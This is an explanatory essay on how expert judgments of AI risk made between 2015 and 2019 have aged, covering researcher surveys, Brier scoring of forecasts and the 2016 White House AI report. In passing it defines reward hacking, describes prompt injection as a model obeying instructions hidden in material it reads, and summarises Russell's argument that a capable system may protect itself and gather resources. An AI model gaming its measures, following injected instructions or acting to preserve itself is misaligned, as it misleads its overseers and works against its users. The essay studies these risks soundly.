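# How Well Expert Judgments of AI Risk from 2015 to 2019 Have Aged

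## The period, the main worries and how to grade a past judgment

Expert judgments of AI risk are statements by researchers, officials and other specialists about what harm artificial intelligence (AI) may cause and which harms to work on preventing first. Between 2015 and 2019 such statements spread from specialist circles into politics. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, counted dozens of government hearings and nearly 20 national AI plans by February 2019, most of them recent. Experts disagreed about which failure modes, the distinct ways an AI system or its use can cause harm, deserved most attention. By December 2026 enough had happened to compare many of their statements with events. People still use the same kinds of reasoning to choose which AI risks to work on, so it is useful to know which kinds led to accurate predictions.

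### AI systems from 2015 to 2019

A typical leading AI system of the period learned from a large set of examples to do one job, such as labelling photographs, translating sentences or winning a game, and could do little else. Progress within those jobs was fast. ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs, was the standard test of image recognition. The best programs' error rate on it fell from 28 per cent in 2010 to under 3 per cent in 2016, compared with about 5 per cent for a person, according to the technical chapter of AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University.

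The most famous results were in games. In 2015 DeepMind, a Google-owned AI laboratory, reached human level on most of 49 Atari video games with a system that learned by trial and error. Its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in March 2016. Programs beat professional poker players in 2017 and a top player of the strategy game StarCraft II by 2019. AI Index warned alongside its list of such milestones that the tasks were "highly specific" and that success at them was no evidence that a system could do anything else. Axios headlined its report on the 2017 edition *AI can beat humans only one game at a time*, which was the common view at the time.

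Language systems came closest to generality. GLUE, a set of nine text-processing tasks, appeared in May 2018, and by June 2019 programs scored above non-expert people on it. But Sam Bowman, whose group at New York University developed the test, told AI Index that "we haven't solved language understanding yet in any satisfying way". In September 2019, the best program scored 67.7 per cent on the harder part of a set of grade-school science questions. Yoav Shoham, who chaired the AI Index, said in VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research investment and impact* (2019) that some conversational systems did well on a reading test but seemed to be fitted to that test alone.

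General assistants came later. *Timeline of AI safety* dates GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator, to 2019 and ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public, to late 2022. An expert who wrote in 2017 about a machine that could read a user's email, write code and act on the user's behalf was therefore describing something nobody had built. One measurement did point toward such a machine, because the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with every two years under the older trend.

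Narrow AI systems were already in use outside the laboratory for face recognition, recommendation and translation. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) recorded that in California alone, more than 500 test vehicles drove themselves over 2 million miles in 2018. Experts who worried about these systems could study actual cases, while those who worried about more capable machines had to rely on theory, analogy or small experiments.

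### The main worries

Six groups of worries recur in the statements of the period.

- Machine-learning researchers and engineers worried about accidents, the unintended harm that an AI system causes when, for example, it misreads its surroundings or pursues a badly specified goal.
- Computer-security specialists, and the machine-learning researchers who shared their interests, worried about attacks on models, above all adversarial examples: inputs that someone alters on purpose so that a model gives a wrong answer, often by a change people would not notice.
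- Security and policy analysts worried about misuse, in which people turn a working system to a bad purpose such as forged video or automated fraud.
- Arms-control campaigners and some defence officials worried about autonomous weapons, which could attack without human approval of each strike.
- Social scientists and the committees that wrote ethics guidelines worried about bias, meaning systems that treat some groups of people unfairly.
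- A smaller circle of philosophers and AI researchers worried that people would lose control over very capable systems, including general AI (AGI), a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks.

Research on AI accidents and research on loss of control had common origins, although many people in the first field had little interest in the second. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated AGI as a threat to human survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then turned their concern into five technical problems that engineers could study. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

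People at the time often sorted these worries into "near-term" issues, which usually included bias, privacy, self-driving car crashes and autonomous weapons, and "long-term" issues, which included superhuman AI. The two camps were sometimes hostile to each other. The near-term camp called the long-term dangers a distraction, and some in the long-term camp thought those dangers were far more important than anything else. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels combined four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how well anyone understands them and how extreme they are. Someone who cares about the lasting effects of today's simple systems, for instance, may fit neither camp.

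The split between accident and misuse also left out some risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed to what they called structural risks, which need neither a malfunction nor a malicious user. For example, if AI made it easier to locate an enemy's missile submarines, governments might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if every system worked as intended.

### Four grades

A warning can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" loses information. In an invented example, a hospital engineer writes in 2016 that within five years software for reading X-rays will miss serious illness because criminals will tamper with the images, and that no other AI problem in medicine will do as much harm. By 2020 the software has missed serious illness at several hospitals, but nobody has tampered with the images. The software learned from one brand of scanner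 and fails on the others. Meanwhile, scheduling software that pushes poorer patients down the waiting list has done more harm.

| Grade | Question | The engineer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Did the predicted problem happen? | Yes, the software missed serious illness |
| Mechanism | Did it happen in the way the expert described? | No, unfamiliar scanners caused the errors |
| Timing | Did it happen when the expert expected? | Yes, within the five years |
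| Rank | Was it as important, relative to other risks, as the expert said? | No, the scheduling software did more harm |

The answer to each question can also be "partly" or "still open".

The second grade matters in practice because a remedy has to address the mechanism behind a problem. A hospital that believed the engineer would have bought protection against tampering and gone on missing sick patients. Commentators made a similar mistake after a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018, when they first blamed brittle vision software. Investigators then found, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. Anyone who had predicted a deadly crash from poor machine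 vision would have been right about the problem but wrong about its cause, and better vision software would not have switched the brake back on.

### What makes grading hard

Many old statements are too vague to be proven wrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in predictions made ten or more years ahead and found this problem repeatedly. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would be 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against measurements. But a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 came true if a champion chess program counts and failed if the machine must reason broadly. Warnings that AI "could" cause harm have the same problem, since they fit every outcome.

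Unstated confidence also makes judgments harder to grade. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result for a person who was 50 per cent sure of each but a bad one for a person who was 90 per cent sure. Anyone can build a good record from safe predictions, so a correct warning deserves more credit when informed people at the time doubted it. Few of the period's warnings about risk can be graded as clearly as the forecasts of Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who published dated predictions, each with a percentage, and later marked them. One of them said that a program using deep learning would finish third or better in an annual StarCraft contest for AI programs. The best such program came fourth, and Brundage marked the forecast "barely false".

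Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it, can also distort the grader's memory. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* separates three forms, which can occur independently: people misremember their earlier judgment, feel that the event was bound to happen, or believe that they knew it all along. In the experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants rated the actual outcome about 61 per cent likely under hindsight instructions and about 50 per cent likely under foresight instructions. The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, lists three attempts to reproduce Baruch Fischhoff's founding 1975 experiment, of which one, with 890 participants, succeeded and two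 failed.

Even a modest bias of this kind can distort how people read old texts. A reader in 2026 knows that chatbots sometimes obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page, and may read that idea into a 2016 sentence about "malicious inputs" whose writer was thinking of altered photographs. Graders can guard against this by working from the dated text and writing down what a reader of that year would have expected from it before they look at what happened.

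The statements people remember are also a poor sample of what experts said. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list predictions that look prescient, while sceptics list famous failures. An earlier study, Muehlhauser (2016), gives two examples from AI. Critics often quote Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, as saying in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, including rough manual work and face-to-face service. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The larger collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined was not very diverse either, as about 70 per cent came from just three groups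 of people. It is fairer to choose a document or survey first and then grade everything in it, including the parts that nobody quotes.

Some warnings lead people to prevent the harm they describe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a case in which nations held off a technology's unintended effects. Someone who graded the ozone scientists only on whether the worst damage arrived would wrongly count their warning as a mistake. GPT-2 may be a similar case in AI. OpenAI at first withheld the full version in 2019, and if little harm followed that year, either the precaution worked or the model was too weak to do much damage. But people can also claim prevention to excuse a warning that was simply wrong. To support the claim, a grader must show that someone acted on the warning and that the action blocked the mechanism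 the expert named. The best evidence is harm in places where nobody took the precaution.

A decade without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that the risk was overstated. Suppose one expert puts the chance of some catastrophe at 1 per cent per decade and a critic puts it at 0.01 per cent. A decade without it was 99 per cent likely on the expert's view and 99.99 per cent likely on the critic's, so it favours the critic by a factor of only 1.01, although the two estimates differ a hundredfold. Frequent, milder harms such as biased decisions produce evidence every month, so warnings about them will score better on occurrence whether or not they are the greater danger. This makes rank, the fourth grade, the hardest to settle. Near misses and small-scale versions of the feared event can help, because they are more common than the event itself.

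Finally, some of these judgments cannot be fully graded yet. They were made seven to eleven years before December 2026, and some concerned the middle of the century. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) asked specialists in forecasting and economics what research on AI forecasting should tackle first, and one of the highest priorities was how to check forecasts that have only partly come due. A warning without a deadline can come true but can never be proved wrong, so simply counting hits makes such warnings look more accurate than they are. If a predicted event has not happened, "no" is a fair grade for occurrence only when the expert named a period and that period has ended. Otherwise the grade is "still open", though it may already be possible to grade steps that the expert expected along the way.

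### Forecasts and priorities

Experts often stated both a forecast (what will happen) and a priority (what people should work on first) in the same sentence. A phrase such as "the most important risk" can mean the most likely harm, the worst harm or the harm most worth working on.

The confusion misdirected at least one well-known dispute. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed they would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that Etzioni and Bostrom differed mostly over how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Andrew Ng, another leading AI researcher, set aside fears of advanced AI for "the same reason I don't worry about overpopulation on Mars". His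 remark was also mainly about priority, since he asked how anyone could work productively on the problem now.

A risk can be a sound priority even if the harm never happens. The value of working on it is roughly *p* × *h* × *r*, where *p* is the probability of the harm, *h* is its size and *r* is the share of it that a given amount of work would remove. If there is a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000,000, work that removes a tenth of that loss is worth 2,000. The same amount of work on a certain loss of 10,000, again removing a tenth, is worth 1,000. The unlikely risk should therefore take priority, even though the loss will not happen in 98 cases out of 100. But if early work could remove only a hundredth of the large loss, its value would fall to 200 and the order would reverse. Much of the disagreement between the camps was about *r*, which depends only indirectly on when superhuman AI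 arrives.

Later readers can check each part of the product against evidence. If the named mechanism turns up in experiments or in milder incidents, the probability was likely not negligible. If engineers later used the methods that early researchers developed, the early work was useful. If later systems were so different that everyone had to start again, waiting would have done little harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a testable claim of this sort in 2019 when they urged governments to start working on shared rules while matters were relatively calm, arguing that agreement takes a long time and would be harder to reach once the risks were close.

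How much priority a risk deserves also depends on what other people are already doing about it. Perrault and colleagues reported that fairness, interpretability and explainability were the concerns mentioned most often in 59 documents on AI ethics. In the same report, only 13 per cent of large companies surveyed said they were acting to reduce risks to fairness, and 19 per cent were doing so for explainability. Bias was widely discussed, but few people inside the companies that used AI were working on it, so extra effort there could still accomplish a good deal. An expert may also correctly foresee a harm but give poor advice on where to work, because others are already dealing with it or because nobody can yet do anything about it.

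## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys are easier to grade than speeches or essays because they have a date and fixed wording. They also record the views of many people who never published any. Three surveys from 2016 to 2019 bear on risk. In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked senior members of the field when machines would far surpass people. In May and June, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran a much longer survey about timelines, technical milestones and dangers. In autumn 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked a similar group about safety research, military work and which institutions they trusted.

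Most respondents thought human-level AI was decades away, and most also thought its risks deserved attention. By late 2026, their forecasts of AI progress in mathematics looked far too slow, but it was too early to judge their forecasts for human-level AI. Their answers on risk are useful for seeing how opinions were distributed, but give very little indication of which failure would come first.

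### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

AAAI, an American association of AI researchers, sent Etzioni's single question to 193 of its Fellows, people with long and significant records in the field. The question was when superintelligence would arrive, and it included Bostrom's definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty Fellows replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019). None chose the next 10 years, six (7.5 per cent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 per cent) chose more than 25 years and 20 (25 per cent) chose "never".

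Etzioni published the results that September under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away lies beyond the foreseeable horizon, and that the 92.5 per cent who chose a later date or "never" therefore saw no threat.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that a danger can be real even if it is distant. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll while publicly warning about superintelligence. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

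Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni had not asked the Fellows about threats, whereas Bostrom had asked experts about them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported answers that four groups of experts gave in 2012 and 2013. One group was the 100 most cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of that group's respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni apologised for a personal remark about Bostrom in his original article, but maintained that claims about AI risk need data and that his own poll had supplied some.

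Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's data could not show that experts felt safe, though the data did count against news stories that made superintelligence sound close. The survey format also hid how likely each Fellow thought superintelligence was within 25 years, which is the information that matters most for risk. A Fellow who gave it a 40 per cent chance in that time and one who gave it 1 per cent would probably both have ticked "more than 25 years", although the first had good reason to want precautions soon.

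No Fellow in the poll expected superintelligence by March 2026, and it had not arrived by then. The next bracket runs to 2041, so only this part of the poll can be judged so far.

### How wording moved the dates

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked for probabilities as well as dates. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the stage when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a stricter standard than AGI because the machines must also be cheaper than people and do physical work. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching this stage within 45 years, or by 2061. A White House report of the same year also placed general AI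 decades away.

Some respondents answered questions about jobs instead. They first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job likely to be among the last to go, and finally estimated when machines could do every occupation. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports median estimates of a 50 per cent chance in 40 years from respondents asked about tasks and in 90 years from those asked about occupations.

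The forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close together, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. Yet the median estimate of the chance of success within 20 years was 10 per cent for tasks and 0.01 per cent for occupations. Respondents also expected AI research to be automated in 50 years, ten years after the arrival of machines that could do everything.

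*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gap between the two dates persisted when the questions were repeated in 2022 and 2023, exceeding sixty years each time. Its preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) offers several possible explanations. Respondents may have imagined physical work only when they thought about jobs. They may have pictured employers actually replacing people, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. Considering particular occupations one by one may also have made full automation seem harder.

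A subtler change of wording also affected the answers. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers. But the median respondent in the first group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance within 40 years, while the median in the second gave it only 30 per cent. Nobody knows which form produces more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two.

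Changing the definition, by contrast, had surprisingly little effect. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the forecasting part of the 2019 survey. The survey set an easier target, machines beating the median paid worker at over 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks, yet respondents still gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching it by 2060. They seem to have had a rough sense that human-level AI was some decades off and to have paid little attention to the exact threshold.

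Respondents also differed widely. In 2016, those with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. Yet more than half of all respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date. Quoting 2061 as "what experts think" leaves out both this spread and the effects of wording, each of which amounts to decades.

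### Expectations of general AI, then and now

The table gives the year by which respondents saw a 50 per cent chance of each outcome. Between 2016 and 2022, the combined date for every task barely changed, while the date for every occupation moved 28 years further away. In 2023 both dates were much earlier. The 2019 figure uses the easier definition and a slightly different method of combining answers.

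| Survey | Respondents | Machines better at every task | Machines better at every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2019 researchers also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the predicted date moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that these specialists expected faster progress. The large revision came in the year after ChatGPT's release, when the predicted date for machines to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier.

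Two founders of DeepMind now expect general AI far sooner. In 2026 Demis Hassabis expected it in two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). In November Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026).

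These statements are not directly comparable with the surveys. Hassabis means human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive work, which could arrive well before machines that do every physical task more cheaply than people. Hassabis and Legg also co-founded one of the companies building such systems, whereas most of the 2016 respondents worked in universities. This is a reason to treat their forecasts with caution, but not to dismiss them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that company leaders' forecasts over the previous 18 months had been only slightly too optimistic, while AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred.

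It is too early to judge the timing in the 2016 forecast of human-level AI. An arrival in 2029 would come 32 years before 2061, the date people quote, but it would be consistent with the full forecast, which gave a 10 per cent chance within nine years. It would show that the respondents had given far too little probability to early dates.

### Scoring the ten-year forecasts

The 2016 respondents also estimated when 32 narrower tasks would become feasible, and their ten-year forecasts fell due in May and June 2026. A Brier score measures how good such forecasts were. It is the average squared gap between each stated probability and what happened:

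*B* = [(*f*₁ − *o*₁)² + (*f*₂ − *o*₂)² + … + (*f*ₙ − *o*ₙ)²] / *n*

Here *f* is the forecast, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *n* is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who always says "50 per cent" scores 0.25.

Four of the medians that AI Impacts published cover two mathematical tasks, truck driving and high-level machine intelligence. For the mathematical tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in less than a year if it chose to. For the other two, the survey asked respondents to consider whether machines could do the work and ignore whether anyone had adopted them.

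The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 1 per cent. The outcome counts as 0 because Hassabis still expects even the cognitive part to take years. The squared error is (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001.

Truck driving had a forecast of 50 per cent, and graders could disagree about the outcome. One might accept a truck that drives itself between depots on a motorway. Another might require it to handle city streets, bad weather and the driver's other duties, all at lower cost than a person. Counting the driverless trucks on the road would not settle the disagreement, because the forecast was not about adoption. The score is the same either way, since (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² both equal 0.25.

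**The Putnam competition** is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, and respondents gave AI a 5 per cent chance of matching its best human entrants by June. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. Putnam questions have known solutions and are far easier. The proof appeared in November, after the forecast fell due, but the definition of "feasible" allows a laboratory almost a year to build the system, so it is reasonable to infer that a winning entrant was feasible by the deadline. That makes the outcome 1 and the squared gap (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025.

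The **publishable theorems** milestone also had a forecast of 5 per cent. It required a system to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and to come up with the theorems. Judged by the quality of the results, AI has passed this test. But VentureBeat points out that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, so a strict grader could deny that the work is autonomous. A lenient grader could answer that the forecast concerned what a laboratory could build, and that people may be choosing the problems because they want to rather than because they have to. The squared gap is 0.9025 if the milestone counts as met and 0.0025 if it does not.

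| Milestone | Forecast for 2026 | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Truck driving | 0.50 | Disputable | 0.2500 |
| Putnam competition | 0.05 | 1 | 0.9025 |
| Publishable theorems, lenient reading | 0.05 | 1 | 0.9025 |
| Publishable theorems, strict reading | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |

The total is 2.0551 on the lenient reading and 1.1551 on the strict one. Dividing by four gives Brier scores of 0.51 and 0.29. Both are worse than the respondents would have scored by giving a probability of 50 per cent each time.

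Four forecasts are too few to judge the whole survey, and a different selection would give a different score. For example, respondents gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would be able to win at top-level poker and a 50 per cent chance that it would be able to beat professional testers at every Atari game. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues count both as achieved, in 2019 and 2020. Adding their squared gaps of 0.09 and 0.25 lowers the average to 0.40 on the lenient reading and 0.25 on the strict one. The medians also come from few respondents. Only 45 considered the Putnam milestone and 31 the theorems, and each group was split between the two forms of the question.

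An earlier and much broader check had more favorable results. In February 2023, Levermore (2023) graded all 32 tasks, using the answers in which respondents had named years. Levermore judged that 10 tasks had been achieved; the respondents had expected about nine by then. The forecasts received a Brier score of 0.21, and lengthening or shortening every timeline by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened it. Progress had been faster than expected in text generation and coding, and slower in robotics and game playing.

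Someone who had guessed the overall success rate, 31 per cent, and assigned it to every milestone would also have scored 0.21. The respondents judged the general pace well, but their detailed knowledge of each task added little to the score. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. For instance, Levermore marked the Atari milestone as not yet met, although Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues had counted it as achieved three years earlier.

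Levermore also marked both mathematical milestones as unmet, so in 2023 the respondents' low forecasts still looked sensible. Researchers had already begun to revise them. Between 2016 and 2019, the date for a 50 per cent chance of success moved 29 years closer for the Putnam competition and 12 years closer for publishable theorems. But these revisions were far too small. In October 2023, as Grace and colleagues reported, respondents still put publishable theorems 22 years away and a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away. AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, three years later.

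Specialists underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics, and they did so again shortly before the advances came, though the size of their error is less clear than its direction. Any judgment of risk that assumed a long wait for such abilities would have made the same mistake.

### What researchers thought about the risks

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked respondents about Russell's argument that a very capable system may pursue an objective that leaves out things people care about, and may protect itself and gather resources to complete its task. Respondents read a summary of the argument and said whether it pointed to an important problem. Eleven per cent said it was not a real problem, 19 per cent said it was not an important one, 31 per cent called it moderately important, 34 per cent called it very important, and 5 per cent placed it among the most important problems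 in the field. In total, 70 per cent thought it at least moderately important, but they had not read any reply to Russell's argument, which may have raised the figure.

Far fewer respondents wanted to work on the problem straight away. Sixty-three per cent said that research on it was less valuable at that time than research on other AI problems, and only about 8 per cent said it was more valuable. Many apparently accepted that the danger could be serious but doubted that early work would reduce it much. News stories could therefore have cited the survey as evidence of either concern or indifference.

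Respondents also estimated how high-level machine intelligence would affect humanity in the long run, assuming it would exist at some point. The median probability was 5 per cent for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, and 20 per cent for an "extremely good" one. Only 29 per cent thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that does AI research rapidly speeds up its own progress, was likely to be broadly correct, so belief in it cannot explain most of this concern.

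No event so far can confirm or refute the 5 per cent estimate, because the condition attached to it has not been met. Estimates have also varied between surveys and with the wording of the question. The median was 2 per cent in 2019, and in 2023 between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts itself warned that the 2016 figure might reflect people's difficulty in judging small probabilities. The 2016 figure is a poor guide to how likely catastrophe was, though it is good evidence that many researchers did not regard the idea as absurd.

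Support for safety research seemed to grow. In 2016, 48 per cent of respondents wanted society to give it more priority. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found 68 per cent in favour in 2019. Of the 3,030 researchers they approached, 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of the questionnaire. But the definition of safety research had changed. In 2016 it meant work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI. By 2019 it meant making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intended, which few engineers would oppose. Some of the rise may come from the new wording.

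Fifty-eight per cent of the researchers strongly opposed other researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 per cent for military logistics. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation began work on autonomous weapons. These answers show what the researchers found acceptable, but they cannot be graded as predictions because they include no forecast of whether such weapons would malfunction, spread or start a war.

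On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), the researchers rated their trust in non-governmental scientific organisations at 2.12, the European Union at 1.98 and the United Nations at 1.74. OpenAI received the highest score of any company, 1.50, and Facebook received 0.58. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56. Zhang and colleagues noted that the bodies researchers trusted most had only a small part in developing or managing AI.

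One question came close to a ranking of dangers. Each respondent received five issues at random from a list of 13 and rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage each one carefully over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

| Issue | Mean rating by researchers |
|---|---|
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.59 |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 2.58 |
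| Failure of critical AI systems | 2.57 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 2.47 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 |
| Medical diagnosis | 2.45 |
| AI cyber attacks | 2.40 |
| AI aligned with human values | 2.35 |
| Unemployment from automation | 2.27 |
| Bias in hiring | 2.18 |
| US–China competition | 1.77 |

The top nine ratings lie within 0.2 of one another, with a margin of error of about 0.1 on each. The list would have been little help to someone dividing a budget between these issues in 2019, because it showed only that researchers considered almost everything important. Ratings of how "important to manage" an issue is also combine a forecast with a judgment about priority. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this explained the low score for US–China competition, because respondents may have thought the risk was real but doubted that careful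 management would help.

Respondents ranked bias in criminal justice first and bias in hiring second to last, although much the same mechanism can bias a model in either setting. They seem to have rated the stakes of each setting, so their ratings are weak evidence of how often a particular kind of system would fail or in what way.

Respondents could also rate only the items on the organisers' list. The list had no entry for reward hacking or for prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. The entry on safe, trustworthy AI aligned with human values could cover both, along with most other ways an AI system might go wrong, so an engineer could not have learned from its rating which of them to prepare for.

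## Government reports, officials' statements and ethics guidelines

A government report can recommend only some measures, whereas survey respondents can call everything important. Between 2016 and 2019, American officials and their scientific advisers mostly recommended action against unreliable, insecure and unfair AI systems, and set aside the possibility that people would lose control of very capable ones. The problems they chose to act on did occur. Their reasons for setting aside loss of control have aged badly, although nobody can yet say how large that danger is.

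### The White House report of October 2016

In 2016 the Obama administration held five public workshops on AI and received 161 written comments in response to a public invitation (Felten and Lyons, 2016). On 12 October the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council agreed with what it described as a consensus of private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". In the covering letter, presidential advisers John Holdren and Megan Smith were more specific, calling it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years.

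The forecast period ends in October 2036, so the forecast is still unresolved, though the founders of DeepMind now expect general AI well before then. Officials had not shortened their estimate three years after the forecast was made. In November 2019, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* told members of Congress that experts generally expected general AI to be "many decades" away.

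The council also explained why it expected a long wait, and its explanation turned out to be wrong. It described narrow AI as a set of separate problems, each of which seemed to need its own methods, so that nobody could stretch one solution into general intelligence. Researchers at the workshops had suggested three signs that this was changing:

- a robot as good as a person at the full range of routine housework;
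- a single method that handled jobs which had previously needed several;
- progress on "transfer learning", so that a model trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

By 2026 large language models had passed the last two tests, but the robot did not yet exist. The council chose useful signs and sensibly recommended that a federal subcommittee watch for them and report to senior officials. It also warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. Leading companies have since stopped publishing how they build their strongest models.

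The council explained well how an AI system can be unfair even when its developers are not prejudiced, which many people assumed was impossible. It used an example from the researcher Moritz Hardt, in which a model learns to spot false names on an online service. Invented names are often unique, so the model treats a unique first name as suspicious. Members of an ethnic group with its own naming customs then lose their accounts more often, simply because the group is small. The council recommended that federal agencies test the fairness of any AI system they used for important decisions about individuals.

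### The "same policies" argument

The council wrote that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", partly because general AI was still distant. It also argued that, in the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the worries were justified. In its view, the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks and to fund some research on more advanced systems.

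If this argument is correct, officials can choose a policy without settling how likely the danger is. The argument applies to measures that are worth their cost anyway, such as research on reliable software, but not to measures that are expensive now and useful only if the larger danger is real.

The argument also depends on governments having time to change course. Barack Obama openly assumed they would in an interview quoted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Obama wanted benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. He thought that with perhaps three to five decades of notice, later generations would "see it coming and figure it out".

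In 2016 even people who feared superintelligence gave the council some support. MIRI, which had advised against broad regulation in its own comments and asked for research instead, called the recommendations on general AI "reasonable". But Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, predicted that machines would eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people. He therefore wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and the government to search for powerful AI systems as it does for nuclear weapons. The council's transparency proposals were much narrower and mainly concerned systems that state and local governments bought with federal grants.

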